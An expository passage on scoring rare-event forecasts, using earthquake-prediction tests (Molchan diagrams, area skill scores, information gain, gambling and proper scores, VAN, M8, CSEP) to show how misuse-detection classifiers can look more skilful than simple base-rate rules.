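For common kinds of misuse, such as fraud and spam, there should be enough cases to tell clearly whether the classifier beats the simple rule. This is much harder to tell for violent attacks because they are rare. If five users attack someone in a year, and the classifier flags two of them while the list of past offenders contains one, the classifier has twice the simple rule's recall, but the difference is only one person.

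## Scoring alarms against the base rate

A tester can compare a misuse classifier with a simple rule by giving both the same number of flags, but the result holds only for that number. If the company raised the classifier's threshold and flagged a tenth as many accounts, the classifier might beat the rule easily or lose to it. Seismologists address this with an error diagram, which charts how a method performs at every threshold. They also call it a Molchan diagram, after the Russian researcher G. Molchan, who proposed it in 1990.

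### Building the diagram

The vertical axis is the miss rate, ν, the share of target events that happened outside every alarm. The horizontal axis, τ, is the share of events that the reference forecast predicts will fall inside the alarms. If the reference forecast predicts 20 earthquakes over the whole test, 5 of them in the places and weeks under alarm, τ is 25%.

To draw the curve, the tester sorts all the cases (places and weeks, or accounts) by the risk score the method gave them. A threshold above the highest score produces no alarms, so the curve starts in the upper left corner, where τ is 0 and ν is 100%. As the tester lowers the threshold, each new case under alarm moves the point to the right by that case's share of the expected events. If the case includes a target event, the point also drops. With 20 events, each one lowers the miss rate by 5 percentage points. Once the threshold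 falls below the lowest score, the alarms cover every case and the curve ends in the lower right corner, with no misses.

The diagonal between those corners, ν = 1 − τ, represents no skill. Random alarms that cover 30% of the expected events will catch about 30% of the real ones. A skilled method has a curve below the diagonal.

The wrong horizontal axis can make an alarm that uses only base rates look skillful. In *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, Kagan gives an example with three zones that cover 10%, 50% and 40% of a region and have 40%, 50% and 10% of its earthquakes. A permanent alarm in the smallest zone catches 40% of the earthquakes. If the horizontal axis, τ, is the share of the area under alarm, it is 10%, and the point lies far below the diagonal. If τ is the share of expected earthquakes in the alarm zone, it is 40%, and the point lies on the diagonal. In *Space-Time Earthquake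 Prediction*, Molchan (2008) proved that strategies that use only each zone's base rate all fall on the diagonal if the tester weights the zones by their event rates, and that with any other weights some of them don't.

Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, calculated both versions for Italy. One of their models, EEPAS, treats every small earthquake as a sign that larger ones may follow nearby. They declared an alarm in a map cell whenever the model's expected earthquake rate there passed a fixed threshold. They traced the curve by changing how long each alarm lasted, and tested the model on the 27 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2012 and 2021. For the weighted version, they took each cell's long-term rate from earthquakes between 1620 and 1959.

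| Length of each alarm | Earthquakes caught | τ by area and time | Gain | τ weighted by past earthquakes | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 14 of 27 | 7.8% | 6.6 | 19% | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 14 of 27 | 21% | 2.5 | 48% | 1.1 |

The gain in the table is the probability gain, the share of events caught divided by the share expected:

G = (1 − ν) / τ

A gain of 1 means no skill. With ten-year alarms, EEPAS seemed to catch two and a half times as many earthquakes as expected by chance, but nearly all of that advantage came from placing alarms in the parts of Italy that have always had earthquakes.

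A single gain can also hide how the gain varies along the curve. Shebalin, Narteau and Holschneider, in *From Alarm-Based to Rate-Based Earthquake Forecast Models*, therefore use the local slope, the gain from the next few alarms alone. Lengthening the EEPAS alarms from six hours to ten years more than doubled their coverage without catching another earthquake, so the gain from the extra coverage was zero.

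### Testing a single point

Even a method with no skill will sometimes land below the diagonal by luck. If the reference forecast is right and the events are independent, each of N events has a probability τ of falling inside an alarm. The probability of at least h hits is then

P = Σ C(N, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = h to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of N. Kossobokov's formula for four or more hits among five Pacific earthquakes is this sum with N = 5 and h = 4.

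For the ten-year alarms in Italy, P is about 0.0004 when τ is measured by area and about 0.4 when τ is weighted by past earthquakes. The six-hour alarms still look skilled after weighting, with P near 0.0001. The true P is higher, because earthquakes in a cluster aren't independent.

This binomial test is valid only if the tester picked the point on the curve beforehand. Someone who calculates P at every threshold and publishes the smallest value will too often find significance in noise. A tester who wants to use the best point can correct for having searched for it. Molchan notes that if events are independent and the method has no skill, the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal follows the distribution used in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

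### Twelve hits in a hundred

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them are targets, meaning their owners will commit a serious violation in the coming year. Of the 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 have an earlier violation on record, including 50 of the targets. A detector flags 1,000 of those 5,000 accounts and catches 12 targets.

A uniform reference gives every account the same risk. The detector flagged 0.1% of the accounts, so we would expect 0.1 hits under this reference. Its 12 hits therefore give a gain of 120. The probability of getting 12 or more hits by luck is negligible. A company could accurately report this gain in a press release.

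Once the tester knows about earlier violations, the reference becomes random flagging among earlier violators. Flagging 1,000 of these 5,000 violators at random would catch, on average, 10 of the 50 targets among them. The detector caught 12, a gain of 1.2. By the binomial formula with N = 50 and τ = 20%, random flagging would catch at least 12 targets 29% of the time.

| Reference forecast | Expected hits | Gain | Probability of 12 or more hits |
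| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every account is equally risky | 0.1 | 120 | practically zero |
| Random choice among earlier violators | 10 | 1.2 | 29% |

The error diagram for all million accounts gives nearly the same answer. The reference places half of the expected targets among the earlier violators, and the detector flagged a fifth of that group, so τ is 10%. The miss rate is 88%, which puts the point two percentage points below the diagonal.

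The detector may have some skill, but one year is too short to establish it. It would have needed 16 hits that year to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. If it kept up its gain of 1.2 for seven years, it would have 84 hits against an expected 70, which would pass.

A second detector might also flag 1,000 accounts, all without an earlier violation, and catch 6 targets, half as many as the first detector. But only 50 of the 995,000 accounts without an earlier violation are targets, so flagging 1,000 of them at random would catch about 0.05 targets. The second detector's gain is therefore about 120, even against the better reference.

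### The area skill score

The curve in an error diagram is awkward to report, so *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) proposed a single number, the area skill score, which equals the area above the curve. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The area skill score is 1 minus the average value of τ at which the falling threshold first catches each event. Under random guessing, these values of τ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 1/√(12N) for N events. That is about 0.06 for 27 events and 0.13 for five. With five events, a method without skill would score above 0.71 about one time in twenty. Zechar and Jordan (2010), in *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments*, derived the exact distribution for unskilled methods.

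In Italy, EEPAS scored 0.71 when Biondini and Gasperini measured alarms by area and 0.63 when they weighted them by past earthquakes. The aftershock model ETAS fell only from 0.92 to 0.90, because it responds to recent earthquakes and depends much less on the long-term map. A rule that declared an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 4.2 to 4.8 did about as well as ETAS.

The experiment that Zechar and Jordan used to demonstrate the score was a ten-year attempt to predict Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. They compared three forecasts:

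- Relative intensity (RI) is a smoothed map of where earthquakes have happened before.
- Pattern informatics (PI) uses pattern recognition to look for changes in earthquake activity.
- The National Seismic Hazard Map, from the US Geological Survey, combines smoothed past earthquakes with background zones and detailed information about known faults.

Neither of the two more elaborate forecasts had a significant gain when RI was the reference. RI plays the same role here as the list of earlier violators, because it contains no theory about what makes an earthquake imminent.

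The result depends on the choice of reference. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* uses the same Californian data with the hazard map as the reference, and both RI and PI then perform significantly better than the map over part of the curve. A developer of PI could truthfully have reported a significant improvement over the government's official map, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that RI, a smoothed map of old earthquakes, could do the same.

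Shebalin and colleagues report that their own model, which looks for places where aftershocks begin unusually soon, outperformed RI in California at the 1% significance level. The comparison included forecasts for July 2009 to December 2010 from a test at the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which independently tests earthquake forecasts.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

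Developers of classifiers usually publish the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve or the area under it (AUC), the measure that DeVries and colleagues used for aftershocks. The ROC curve's vertical axis is recall, which equals 1 − ν, so it is the error diagram's vertical axis turned upside down. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of harmless accounts that are flagged, while τ with a uniform reference is the share of all accounts that are flagged. When targets are rare, nearly all accounts are harmless, so the two shares are almost equal. In the example, the first detector's false positive rate is 0.0988% and its τ is 0.1%.

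For rare events, then, the ROC curve and AUC are nearly equivalent to an error diagram with a uniform reference and the area skill score against that reference. A classifier can get a high AUC just by ranking groups by their base rates. In the example, ranking all earlier violators above everyone else, in random order within each group, gives an AUC of 0.75.

Inactive accounts can raise the figure much further. Suppose 900,000 of the million accounts are dormant and all the targets are among the other 100,000. A system that ranks active accounts above dormant ones, and otherwise orders them at random, has an AUC of 0.95. The seismologists Biondini and Gasperini avoided the same problem by excluding areas where earthquakes hardly ever happen, such as Sardinia, because including them would have made every method look better.

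A tester can remove this advantage by comparing each target only with harmless accounts that have the same history and level of activity. Both of these rules would then score 0.5. A weighted error diagram removes the advantage for the whole population at once.

AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A company that can review 1,000 of its million accounts uses only the first 0.1% of the horizontal axis, but a classifier could raise its AUC by ranking the other 99.9% better. The area skill score has the same weakness when it covers the full range of τ. The tester can stop at a smaller τ, but Zechar and Jordan recommend the full range for significance tests because it tends to have more statistical power. A company with few target events may have to choose between a precise estimate averaged over all thresholds and an imprecise one for the threshold it uses.

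### Information gain

Some systems produce a probability for each case instead of an alarm. Turning the probabilities into alarms throws information away, since a forecast of 2% and one of 90% might both pass the threshold. The information gain uses the probabilities directly. For n events, it is

I = (1/n) Σ log₂(pᵢ / ξᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecast gave to event i and ξᵢ is the probability that the reference gave to it. The unit is bits per event. One bit means that the forecast typically gave the events twice the probability that the reference did, and 2 raised to the power I gives the matching probability gain. Both forecasts must expect the same total number of events, or a forecaster could improve the score by raising every probability.

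A forecast based only on earlier violations would give accounts with such violations a probability of 1% and all others about 1 in 20,000. The uniform reference gives every account 1 in 10,000. Compared with that reference, the forecast multiplies the probability by 100 for half of the targets and roughly halves it for the other half, an average gain of 2.8 bits per event. A classifier that scores 2.9 bits per event over the uniform reference would therefore improve on this simple forecast by only 0.1 bits.

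Kagan calculated such scores for long-term forecasts of the north-west and south-west Pacific, measured against an even spread of earthquakes. The scores were about 2.4 and 3.4 bits, or gains of roughly 5 and 10. Kagan warned that they depend on where the region ends, because extending it into quiet areas would raise them considerably. Worldwide gains range from about 10 to 25. He therefore considered a forecast for the whole Earth the proper test. He also redrew the error diagram with the forecast as its baseline, but only to make it easier to read. Earthquakes are so concentrated in narrow belts that the interesting parts of the ordinary curve are squeezed against the axes.

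His north-west Pacific forecast scored 3.6 bits on the 1977–2003 earthquakes he built it from and 2.4 bits on those of 2004–2006, which correspond to gains of about 12 and 5. He had smoothed the map to allow for earthquakes in new places, and a forecast that followed the old data more closely would probably have had a wider gap between the two scores.

*On Earthquake Predictability Measurement* (Kagan, 2007) explains how the information score relates to the error diagram. The diagram determines the score, but very different diagrams can have the same score. In the north-west Pacific, for instance, a score of 2.4 bits could come from a forecast that put all earthquakes evenly into 19% of the area, or one that put 83% of them into 8% of the area and scattered the rest.

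With enough events, information gain can identify real improvements over a map of past earthquakes. In *Ranking some global forecasts with the Kagan information score*, Bird (2018) reports that a hybrid model called GEAR1 consistently beat both of the forecasts it combined, one based on smoothed past earthquakes and the other on the movement of tectonic plates. The comparison covered three years of earthquakes that happened after the forecasts were fixed.

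### Paying more for unlikely hits

Predicting an earthquake in Japan is easier than predicting one of the same size in a quiet part of California, but counting hits gives both predictions equal weight. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) describes the gambling score as accounting for how hard each event was to guess.

The forecaster stakes one credit on every alarm. If the reference forecast gave the alarm a probability p of success, a hit earns (1 − p)/p credits and a false alarm loses the one credit. A hit therefore earns 1 credit if p was 50% and 49 credits if p was 2%. If the reference probability is correct, the average profit is p × (1 − p)/p − (1 − p), which is zero. A forecaster can therefore expect to profit only by using information that the reference forecast doesn't include.

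Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, applied the score to Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), an algorithm that searches for chains of small earthquakes. RTP had become famous in 2003, when its developers claimed two successful predictions of large earthquakes. By 2009 it had issued 29 alarms. Four were hard to judge. Two were announced without a time limit, one was ambiguous about how to measure magnitude, and the developers declared the fourth after the earthquake had happened because data arrived late.

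If we count all four as hits, RTP won 84.4 credits, and fewer than 0.009% of a million simulated gamblers did better. The gamblers bet for or against each alarm according to the reference probabilities. On a strict reading, which counts one of the four as a false alarm and leaves out the other three, RTP lost 4.15 credits, and nearly 94% of the gamblers did better.

Two of the disputed alarms account for about 80 of the 84.4 credits. The reference had given each of them a chance of less than 3%, so each earned around 40 credits. The score is generally vulnerable to lucky hits on unlikely events. In the accounts example, a hit on an account without an earlier violation earns nearly 20,000 credits. A detector that flags 1,000 such accounts at random has about a 5% chance of at least one hit, and a single hit would leave it about 19,000 credits ahead. The simulations are therefore essential,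 because the number of credits alone doesn't show how easily luck could have produced them.

The gambling score also didn't penalize RTP for seven large earthquakes that struck inside its study regions but outside its alarms. Zechar and Zhuang defend this by arguing that RTP never predicted the absence of an earthquake, so it had placed no bet outside its alarms. A company could use the same argument to leave out every attacker its classifier missed. Any report of the gambling score should therefore include recall.

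### Proper scores

A later version of the gambling score removes the house and scores several forecasts against each other. It splits each forecast's stake between "event" and "no event" in proportion to the forecast's probabilities, then divides the pot among the winning bets. This is called parimutuel betting, and CSEP has used it to rank earthquake forecasts.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that this score can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability that the forecaster doesn't believe. A score is proper if nobody can expect to do better than by reporting the true probability. If S(p | p\*) is the average score of forecast p when the true probability is p\*, and higher scores are better, a proper score satisfies

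S(p\* | p\*) ≥ S(p | p\*) for every p and p\*

It is strictly proper if only the true probability achieves the maximum.

The parimutuel score fails this condition whenever three or more forecasts compete. Write p̄ for the average of all the forecasts. The expected winnings of forecast i are

(pᵢ − p̄)(p\* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If the others' forecasts are too high on average, the true probability lies below p̄, and a forecaster makes money by reporting a probability below p̄. Reporting less than the true probability can earn even more. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, one forecaster reports exactly that, another reports 0.3%, and a third reports zero, which rules the event out. The third has the highest expected winnings.

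The score is proper with two forecasts, but the bias returns if a tester pairs each candidate separately with a poor reference and then ranks the candidates by their winnings. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference is 0.4%, a candidate that forecasts zero again beats one that forecasts the true probability. Serafini and colleagues tested an exactly right forecast and one that was three times too low on 10,000 map cells, using a reference five times too high. The ranking favoured the wrong forecast 33% of the time and the right one less than 0.01% of the time, and the rest of the time it showed no clear preference.

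This matters for misuse detection because the reference base rate is often a crude estimate. If a vendor knew its product would be ranked against an inflated estimate of the number of dangerous users, it could gain by understating every risk.

The logarithmic score and the Brier score are two common alternatives, and both are strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and information gain is closely related to it. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

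The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply on rare events. Under the Brier score, forecasting p when the true probability is p\* adds an expected loss proportional to (p − p\*)². If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero therefore does better than a forecast of 3 in 1,000. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty as soon as one event happens. The logarithmic score is probably the better choice for a system meant to warn of attacks, though a single event can dominate the result.

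A proper score is guaranteed to rank the right forecast first only on average. In the same case of 10,000 cells, the right forecast is 10 events and the low one is about 3. Serafini and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the difference in proper scores. These favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 events happen, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. When the higher forecast is right, more than 12 events happen only about a fifth of the time. The data therefore usually can't show which of the two forecasts is better, even though they differ by a factor of three.

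### What happens as events get rarer

Several standard scores become uninformative when the target event is very rare. Suppose a system always issues as many flags as there are target events, and the events get harder to catch as they get rarer.

| Base rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| Peirce's score | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
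| Gilbert's score | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gain over a uniform reference | 5 | 100 | 2,000 |

Accuracy approaches 100%, as it did for Finley's tornado forecasts. Peirce's score, which is recall minus the false positive rate, falls towards zero along with recall because the false positive rate is already negligible. Gilbert's score also falls. The gain grows enormously because its denominator shrinks faster than recall.

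A reader of this table could conclude that the system is nearly perfect, nearly useless or improving rapidly. The scores would move in the same directions for many different systems, so comparing them across kinds of harm is risky. A gain of 2,000 for bioweapons and 5 for spam doesn't mean a company is better at detecting bioweapons than spam. It is safer to compare two methods on the same events and to publish the counts, as Köppen wanted to do with Finley's tornado forecasts.

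### Choosing the threshold by cost

The number of accounts a company should flag depends on the costs, so none of these scores determines it. If each flag costs C and catching a target prevents harm worth H, the total cost is lowest when the company flags every account whose risk is greater than C/H. This formula makes precise Nichols's principle that graver dangers justify warnings at lower probabilities. Molchan derives the equivalent rule for earthquake alarms. On an error diagram with a uniform reference, the best threshold is at the point, normally below the diagonal, where a line of equal total cost just touches the method's curve.

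If a company considers preventing one attack to be worth 1,000 reviews, it should review accounts with a risk above 1 in 1,000. The earlier violators in the example, at 1 in 100, qualify as a group. If the company considers sending police to someone's home to be as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold for a police visit is 1 in 10. That is ten times the group's risk, so membership of the group doesn't justify a visit. H should include only the harm that the flag would prevent. If a review stops one attack in ten, the threshold for a review rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

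A developer who picks a threshold by maximising a score is implicitly deciding how many false alarms catching one target is worth. Peirce's score, for example, is highest when the system flags every account whose risk is above the population average. With 100 targets among a million accounts, that average is 1 in 10,000, so the developer has treated catching one target as worth flagging about 10,000 harmless accounts. That might be reasonable if a flag leads to a quick automated check, but not if it closes the account.

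The relative harm of missed events and false alarms can also help a tester choose among proper scores. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models for Italy. One came first under a quadratic score and another under a score based on the Poisson distribution, although forecasters do best under both by forecasting honestly. Each score is in effect an average over many possible probability thresholds for acting. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives more weight to low ones. Since people need to act on small probabilities when an earthquake could kill thousands, the Poisson ranking better fits the decisions they face. The same reasoning would apply to violent attacks.

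The weighted error diagram is the wrong tool for deciding whom to flag, because optimising it favours cases whose risk has risen most relative to their own base rate. An account whose risk has gone from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a gain of 20. A typical earlier violator, whose risk is still at its base rate of 1 in 100, has a gain of 1 but is ten times as likely to be a target. A company with time for only one review should read the earlier violator's messages, even though it needs no classifier to find that account.

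## Fixing the claim and the test in advance

Every score described so far starts from a count of hits, and people can disagree about that count even after the events are over. In Greece, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos developed an earthquake prediction method, called VAN after their initials, that relies on electrical signals in the ground. They sent telegrams before some of the earthquakes they later claimed as successes. According to Luen and Stark, participants in a 1996 debate about VAN in *Geophysical Research Letters* couldn't agree on how many earthquakes it had predicted, much less on whether that was more than expected by chance.

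### Seven hits or three

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, applied the VAN group's latest rules to the group's earthquake predictions from 1987 to 1989. To count as a hit, an earthquake had to be of magnitude 5 or more, within 0.7 of the predicted magnitude, near the predicted place and within a time limit. The limit was 11 days after a single electrical signal, 22 days after several, and "of the order of 1 month" after a gradual change. The group mentioned distances of 30 km and 50 km without choosing between them, so Kagan used 100 km, as an earlier evaluator had. He left out one prediction because its time limit was too vague to test.

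That left 28 predictions, and seven earthquakes in the Greek catalogue matched them. When Kagan shuffled the dates of the earthquakes, an average of 3.3 matched by chance. He then repeated the test with other reasonable choices.

| Version of the test | Hits | Chance of at least as many by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greek catalogue | 7 | 3.6% |
| Greek catalogue, one aftershock removed | 6 | 3.3% |
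| Greek catalogue, more aftershocks removed | 3 | 35% |
| US catalogue | 6 | 10–12% |
| Automatic alarm instead of VAN, Greek catalogue | 7 | 0.4% |

VAN passes the usual 5% threshold with the Greek catalogue but fails it with the American one. A stricter definition of an aftershock removes four of the seven hits. Even the favourable rows overstate VAN's success, because the VAN group had revised its rules after seeing the earthquakes. Kagan thought this should, in principle, disqualify any statistical result.

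The automatic alarm got as many hits as VAN without using any electrical measurements. But Kagan chose the alarm's time and distance settings after some experimentation on the same earthquakes, so he also had a little freedom to fit it to the results, as VAN did. The alarm had two adjustable settings, and VAN had six.

Another group evaluating VAN counted four successes and one failure after changing the minimum magnitude, the length of the alarms and the catalogue. Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, judged the whole assessment inconclusive because each evaluator had to decide subjectively what the hypothesis was. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions*, likewise called the question of which events count as predicted a key issue in the dispute.

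### What a testable prediction contains

Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, set five requirements for any method that switches an alarm on or off:

1. a numerical description of the measurements that trigger an alarm
2. a numerical description of the predicted earthquakes, with ranges of time, place and magnitude
3. documents recording every previous alarm
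4. a complete list of the earthquakes it predicted
5. a complete list of the earthquakes it failed to predict.

VAN failed the first two. Its telegrams went out in advance but didn't fully specify the events, so a reader could decide afterwards what they had meant.

A companion paper by Jackson, *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, gives an example of an adequately worded prediction. The example predicts an earthquake of magnitude 6.0 or more between 1 January 1996 and 1 January 1997, Greenwich time, less than 20 km deep and inside a box that contains California. It also specifies which catalogue to use for the magnitude, which to use for the location, and the date on which to consult them. These details matter because seismologists use several magnitude scales, and catalogues disagree.

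A precisely worded prediction can still be likely to come true by chance. Earthquakes that fit Jackson's example happen about 1.5 times a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−1.5), or 78%. A record of predictions therefore needs to include this reference probability for each one.

Seismologists gave a 95% probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault, between 1983 and 1993, but they never rigorously defined which earthquakes would qualify. None came in that period. Parkfield had averaged one such earthquake every 22 years, which gave a 37% chance of one in any ten years, so even a success would have been weak evidence. Jackson writes that most of the scientists involved responded to the failure by modifying the parameters and keeping the theory. He recommends stating in advance what would end a test, and he allows no adjustments while it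 runs. He warns that an earthquake just outside the predicted area creates a strong temptation to move the boundary.

### The M8 algorithm

M8 came much closer than VAN to meeting these requirements. This Russian algorithm counts recent earthquakes inside large circles and declares a five-year alarm, or "time of increased probability", when the pattern looks threatening. Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues (1999) point out in *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* that M8's developers had published its full definition before they began predicting in real time.

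On past data, M8 seemed to predict 39 of 44 strong earthquakes with alarms that covered 20% of the available space and time. Jackson objected that this comparison ignored how unevenly earthquakes are spread over the map. He also found it unclear whether an alarm meant that the risk in a circle was higher than elsewhere or only higher than usual for that circle.

*Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (1997) reports a test of the M8 algorithm on new earthquakes. For January 1985 to July 1991, M8 would have predicted eight of ten strong earthquakes, and random alarms did as well in only 2.87% of trials. In the forward test, from July 1991 to July 1995, M8 predicted five of nine, and random alarms did as well in 53% of trials. The forward test therefore gave no evidence of skill, although with so few earthquakes the fall from eight in ten to five in nine could be due to chance.

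Kossobokov and colleagues claimed a significance level "beyond 99%" for the largest earthquakes because they had predicted four out of five. For a lower magnitude threshold, their levels were only 81% and 92%. Luen and Stark object that the calculation ignored clustering in time and held the alarms fixed. The 99% claim also depended on a single earthquake. If the alarms covered 20% of the expected earthquakes, three hits instead of four would have raised the probability of getting at least that many by luck from 0.7% to nearly 6%.

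M8's later record is hard to interpret. By 2009 it had caught more than half of about two dozen earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more since 1985, but that total includes the years before real-time prediction began. After large earthquakes in New Zealand and Chile in 2016, *Testing an Earthquake Prediction Algorithm* reported that M8 gave alarms in both places, in circles added to those of the global test, and that the 1992 settings apparently needed revision. These two earthquakes can't count as hits in the old test, though a wider area may well be sensible for the next one. Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, judge that M8 and similar methods have typically failed to beat simple maps of past earthquakes when tested on future ones.

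### A shared test

M8's developers had fixed their method in advance, but they still calculated and announced their own results. In the early 2000s, the Southern California Earthquake Center and the US Geological Survey took that job away from the modellers. They set up the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project, or RELM, which grew into CSEP. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, describe a procedure with these steps:

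1. The participants agree on a region, divide it into cells and magnitude ranges, and choose a test period. RELM covered California for five years from 1 January 2006, with earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above as targets.
2. They agree on an official earthquake catalogue. Neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret it afterwards.
3. Each modeller submits the expected number of earthquakes for every cell and magnitude range before the test starts. Nothing in the forecast remains adjustable.
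4. If a forecast changes from day to day, the modeller deposits the source code instead, and the testing centre runs it.
5. The centre scores every forecast with the same tests.

Before CSEP, researchers usually tested models on past earthquakes. In a pseudoprospective test, researchers hide part of the past record from the model, as the 2025 comparison of two aftershock models in China did. But a modeller who already knows about an earthquake may build that knowledge into the model, even unconsciously, and only testing on future earthquakes rules this out.

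SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)* lists reducing the controversy around earthquake prediction as one of the project's aims. By 2018, CSEP had centres in California, New Zealand, Japan and Europe and was testing more than 400 models and versions.

Several of the standard tests ask whether the real earthquakes are consistent with a forecast. Bray and Schoenberg explain what each one examines.

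| Test | What it compares with the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| N-test | the total number of earthquakes |
| S-test | where they happened |
| M-test | how large they were |
| L-test | the probability of the whole record: number, place and size together |

For the L-test, the centre uses the forecast to simulate thousands of earthquake records. The forecast fails if the real record is much less probable under it than most of the simulated ones. The R-test compares two forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the real record.

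### What the tests found

The main lesson from California was that small past earthquakes, down to magnitude 2, are a good guide to where moderate and strong ones will happen over the next five to ten years. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that maps based on these small earthquakes predicted better than many forecasts based on faults, ground deformation or plate movements. The official Californian forecast of the time, which influenced building codes and insurance rates, was also consistent with the earthquakes of 2007–2016 and did better than most of its RELM competitors. CSEP kept the forecasts unchanged after the first five years, so the second five years tested them again.

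Aftershock models did well over short periods. During major aftershock sequences, they gave probabilities 100 to 1,000 times higher than models with constant rates. The first models based on the physics of stress did poorly on a Californian sequence from 1992, and a second generation did much better on a New Zealand sequence from 2010–2012. Both of these tests used past data.

A similar experiment began in Italy in August 2009 with eighteen forecasts for the following five or ten years and models that produced short-term forecasts. Brehmer and colleagues later compared three of the short-term models and two weighted averages of them on earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. They scored seven-day forecasts for 8,993 map cells on 5,514 dates. The average used in Italy's operational forecasting system scored slightly worse than one of the three models it combined, 2.73 against 2.71 on a scale where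 lower is better. Several models were also poorly calibrated, meaning that the numbers of earthquakes they predicted differed systematically from the actual numbers. The data begin in April 2005, more than four years before the experiment, so this comparison is only partly prospective.

The 2026 results from Igilik's blind test and Zhu's QuakeGen, described earlier, give a similar picture of slow progress.

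In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, two researchers close to CSEP, write that its founders hoped for clear improvements in forecasting large earthquakes, but that the steps so far "have been very small". The best RELM model became one part of California's next official forecast, but as far as they know, CSEP has never influenced the fault models that account for most of the estimated hazard. They still consider CSEP a remarkable achievement, because without it seismologists would keep announcing models that work only on old data. They expect a very large number of forecasts from AI, and think that CSEP's rules "might be the only guardian" against false declarations of success.

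### Faults in the agreed tests

Fixing a test in advance also locks in its mistakes. Participants in the CSEP-Italy earthquake forecasting experiment agreed to treat earthquake counts as Poisson, with a variance equal to the mean. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, checked this assumption against a century of Italian earthquakes, divided into 20 five-year periods. The mean was 8.55 earthquakes per period and the variance was 23.73. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the range that should have contained 95% of them, when only one should have. Under the agreed rule, a forecast with the right average would therefore fail too often. These data were available before the experiment began, so a rehearsal could have caught the problem.

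The consistency tests were also bad at ranking forecasts. Clements, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer (2011), in *Residual analysis methods for space-time point processes with applications to earthquake forecast models*, applied two of them to five Californian forecasts while the RELM test was still running. The N-test rejected all five, so it couldn't identify the best one. The L-test mostly repeated the N-test's result, because the probability of a whole record depends heavily on the number of earthquakes, which the N-test already checks. Clements and colleagues may have caused part of the failure themselves. Because there were so few large earthquakes, they lowered the minimum magnitude from 4.95 to 3.95 and extended the three five-year forecasts to magnitudes that those forecasts hadn't covered.

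A better forecast can even get a worse test result. Bray and Schoenberg describe a comparison of five models in which the one that gave the real earthquakes the highest probability had the lowest P-value on the L-test. This happens because the test compares each forecast with simulations generated from that forecast. If those simulations vary widely, almost any outcome looks normal, so a company that predicted "between zero and 10,000 attacks" would pass every year.

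*On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (Molchan, 2011) showed that the R-test can make two forecasts reject each other. Suppose they agree everywhere except in two cells. The first expects 1.9% of all earthquakes in cell A and 0.1% in cell B, and the second expects the reverse. After 300 earthquakes, each cell has had three, a record to which both forecasts gave the same probability. If the first forecast were right, there should have been about six earthquakes in A and none in B, which would be much more probable under the first forecast than the second. The test therefore rejects the first in favour of the second, and by the same reasoning rejects the second in favour of the first. Both are indeed wrong about these two cells, but the test doesn't show whether they are right about the rest of the map, where they agree.

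He also proved that with tiny cells, most of which contain no earthquakes, the likelihood tests can keep accepting a wrong forecast no matter how much data is collected. His remedy was larger cells with several earthquakes in each. In CSEP's global experiment, which divided the Earth into more than six million cells, some tests couldn't reliably reject even forecasts that contained no information.

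In response, seismologists have replaced some of the early tests, added tests that compare two forecasts directly, and developed grids with small cells where earthquakes are common and large cells elsewhere. Brehmer and colleagues showed that the formula behind the likelihood tests is a valid way to score expected numbers even when the counts aren't Poisson, and they proposed a better test for the difference between two forecasts. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer would stop using the consistency tests to compare models. They also complain that outsiders find it hard to obtain CSEP's forecasts. SCEC is working on this by assembling all the forecasts and evaluations into one data set.

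### How many events a test needs

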